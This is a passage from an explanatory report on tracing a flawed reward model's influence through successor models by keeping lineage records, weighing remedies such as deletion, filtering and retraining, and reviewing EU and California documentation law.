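| Policy 1 | Starting checkpoint; reward models and weights used, and at which steps; reward code |
| Outputs | For each answer, the policy checkpoint, the system prompt and any score used to select it |
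| Policy 2 | Starting checkpoint; identifiers of the fine-tuning examples; rewards used |
| B | Starting checkpoint; identifiers of the pairs; who labelled them, and under which instructions |

A program can then search the records. It starts with P and repeatedly adds every component that has an affected input:

$$D_0 = \{P\}, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\,c : \mathrm{inputs}(c) \cap D_k \neq \varnothing\,\}$$

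Here $D_k$ is the set of possibly affected components after $k$ rounds, and $\mathrm{inputs}(c)$ is the set of things used to make $c$. The search finds A in the first round, policy 1 in the second, the outputs in the third, and policy 2 and B in the fourth. If nobody recorded which policy produced the outputs, the search stops after two rounds and misses the public assistant and the reward model for the next assistant. Most of the publishers and users in Ajibode and colleagues' survey traced a model no further back than its immediate parent, which is not far enough to connect B with P.

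Detailed records can also save money. Because P has batch numbers, the company can relabel just 10,000 comparisons, at a cost of $10,000 to $100,000 if each costs $1 to $10. Without batch numbers, it might have to relabel all 100,000, which would cost ten times as much.

The search finds what the fault could have affected, but the company still has to test what the fault actually changed. It could check whether policy 2 sounds equally confident in its right and wrong answers. To test B, it could write confident and hesitant versions of the same answers and compare the scores B gives them.

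### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | Future use of A | Policy 1, its outputs, policy 2 and B |
| Filter the outputs | The obvious examples in future training data | Whatever policy 2 and B have already learned |
| Retrain B | The reward for policy 3 | The public assistant |
| Retrain policy 2 | The public assistant, if the new run uses clean data | B, and therefore policy 3 |

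Deleting reward model A is the easiest remedy but the least useful, and it can do harm because the company needs A to study the fault and to compare old runs with new ones. It is better to stop using A in training and keep a copy with restricted access, as Luccioni and colleagues suggest for datasets. Engineers can then compare how A and its replacement rank a fixed set of answers.

An imperfect filter keeps some bad examples and discards some good ones. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 fine-tuning examples are overconfident, and a filter catches 80% of them while wrongly removing 5% of the sound ones. The company loses 1,900 good examples and keeps 400 bad ones, which lowers the bad examples' share from 5% to about 1.1%. Even a much better filter might leave something behind, as happened in experiments Forethought describes, although the filtering model was told which attitude to look for.

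Retraining B may be unnecessary, because its labels are new and the labellers may have penalised false certainty. But if policy 1 sounded certain in both answers of most pairs, B could have kept a bias from its starting checkpoint. In that case the company needs comparisons that include more hesitant answers, perhaps from a policy older than A. Buying 30,000 comparisons would cost $30,000 to $300,000 and take weeks. The new reward model could also have faults nobody has seen before, so the company should optimise a small policy against it before using it for policy 3.

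Retraining policy 2 is usually the slowest remedy, and it fails if the company reuses the unfiltered outputs. Whether it is worth the delay depends on the harm. An assistant that gives confident wrong answers about medicines probably justifies a new run, or a return to an older version in the meantime. If the problem is a harmless verbal habit, the company could reasonably wait for policy 3. In either case, it should postpone policy 3 until it has tested B, because a delay does far less harm than a third affected generation.

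### Why companies may prefer the fault they know

Companies also have reasons to leave a known fault alone. Forethought distinguishes four forces that carry a model's behaviour into its successors. New models learn from old models' outputs and from what people write online about those old models. Company staff have agreed on a standard of behaviour, built training pipelines around it and grown attached to it. Users and software developers get used to how a model behaves. The public may come to expect certain behaviour and object when a company changes it.

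Forethought's argument about institutions concerns the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave, but it also applies well to reward models. Behaviour that has been through billions of conversations is less likely to surprise, so a cautious manager may prefer a small known fault to an unknown one. That can be the right decision for one release, but over several releases more and more models and datasets depend on the faulty component, which makes it harder to replace.

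Forethought proposes preparing for a change before it becomes urgent, by developing alternative training data, environments and tests and running trials on small internal models. For a reward model, this could mean keeping a second model, trained on different preference data, ready for use. The company would have to pay for labels and upkeep on a model it might never need, but it could respond to a fault in days instead of months. Forethought expects narrow, noticeable habits to be fairly easy to train away and abstract attitudes to be much harder. Unwarranted certainty is probably closer to an attitude than to a habit like mentioning goblins.

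### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The documentation must cover the training methods, what the provider designed the model to optimise for, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. For models with systemic risk, it must also cover adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. A provider would find it hard to explain what a model optimises for without mentioning its reward, but the Act does not list reward models or preference data by name, or require providers to say which later models learned from a component.

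Two California laws require AI developers to report on their work, but neither requires the kind of lineage record that the company in the example needs. AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, and its definition of training includes fine-tuning. Under SB 53, passed in 2025, developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents, and the largest of them must also publish a safety framework.

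The EU's documentation rules and AB 2013 both refer to the data used to train a model, but whether this includes preference data is open to dispute. In the example, the company trained reward model A on preference data P, but did not train policy 1 directly on P. A regulator might argue that P helped to train policy 1 through A, while the company might argue that P is training data only for A.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) expresses the hope that standardised Reward Reports will eventually form part of a certification procedure for systems trained by reinforcement learning. For now, orders to delete models may give companies a stronger incentive to keep lineage records. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and Ever, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to train facial recognition without properly telling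 them. Ever had to delete the photos of customers who had closed their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. If a regulator ordered a company to delete P, the company would have to work out whether the order also covered A, policy 1, policy 2 and B. Without lineage records, it might not know that they were connected to P.
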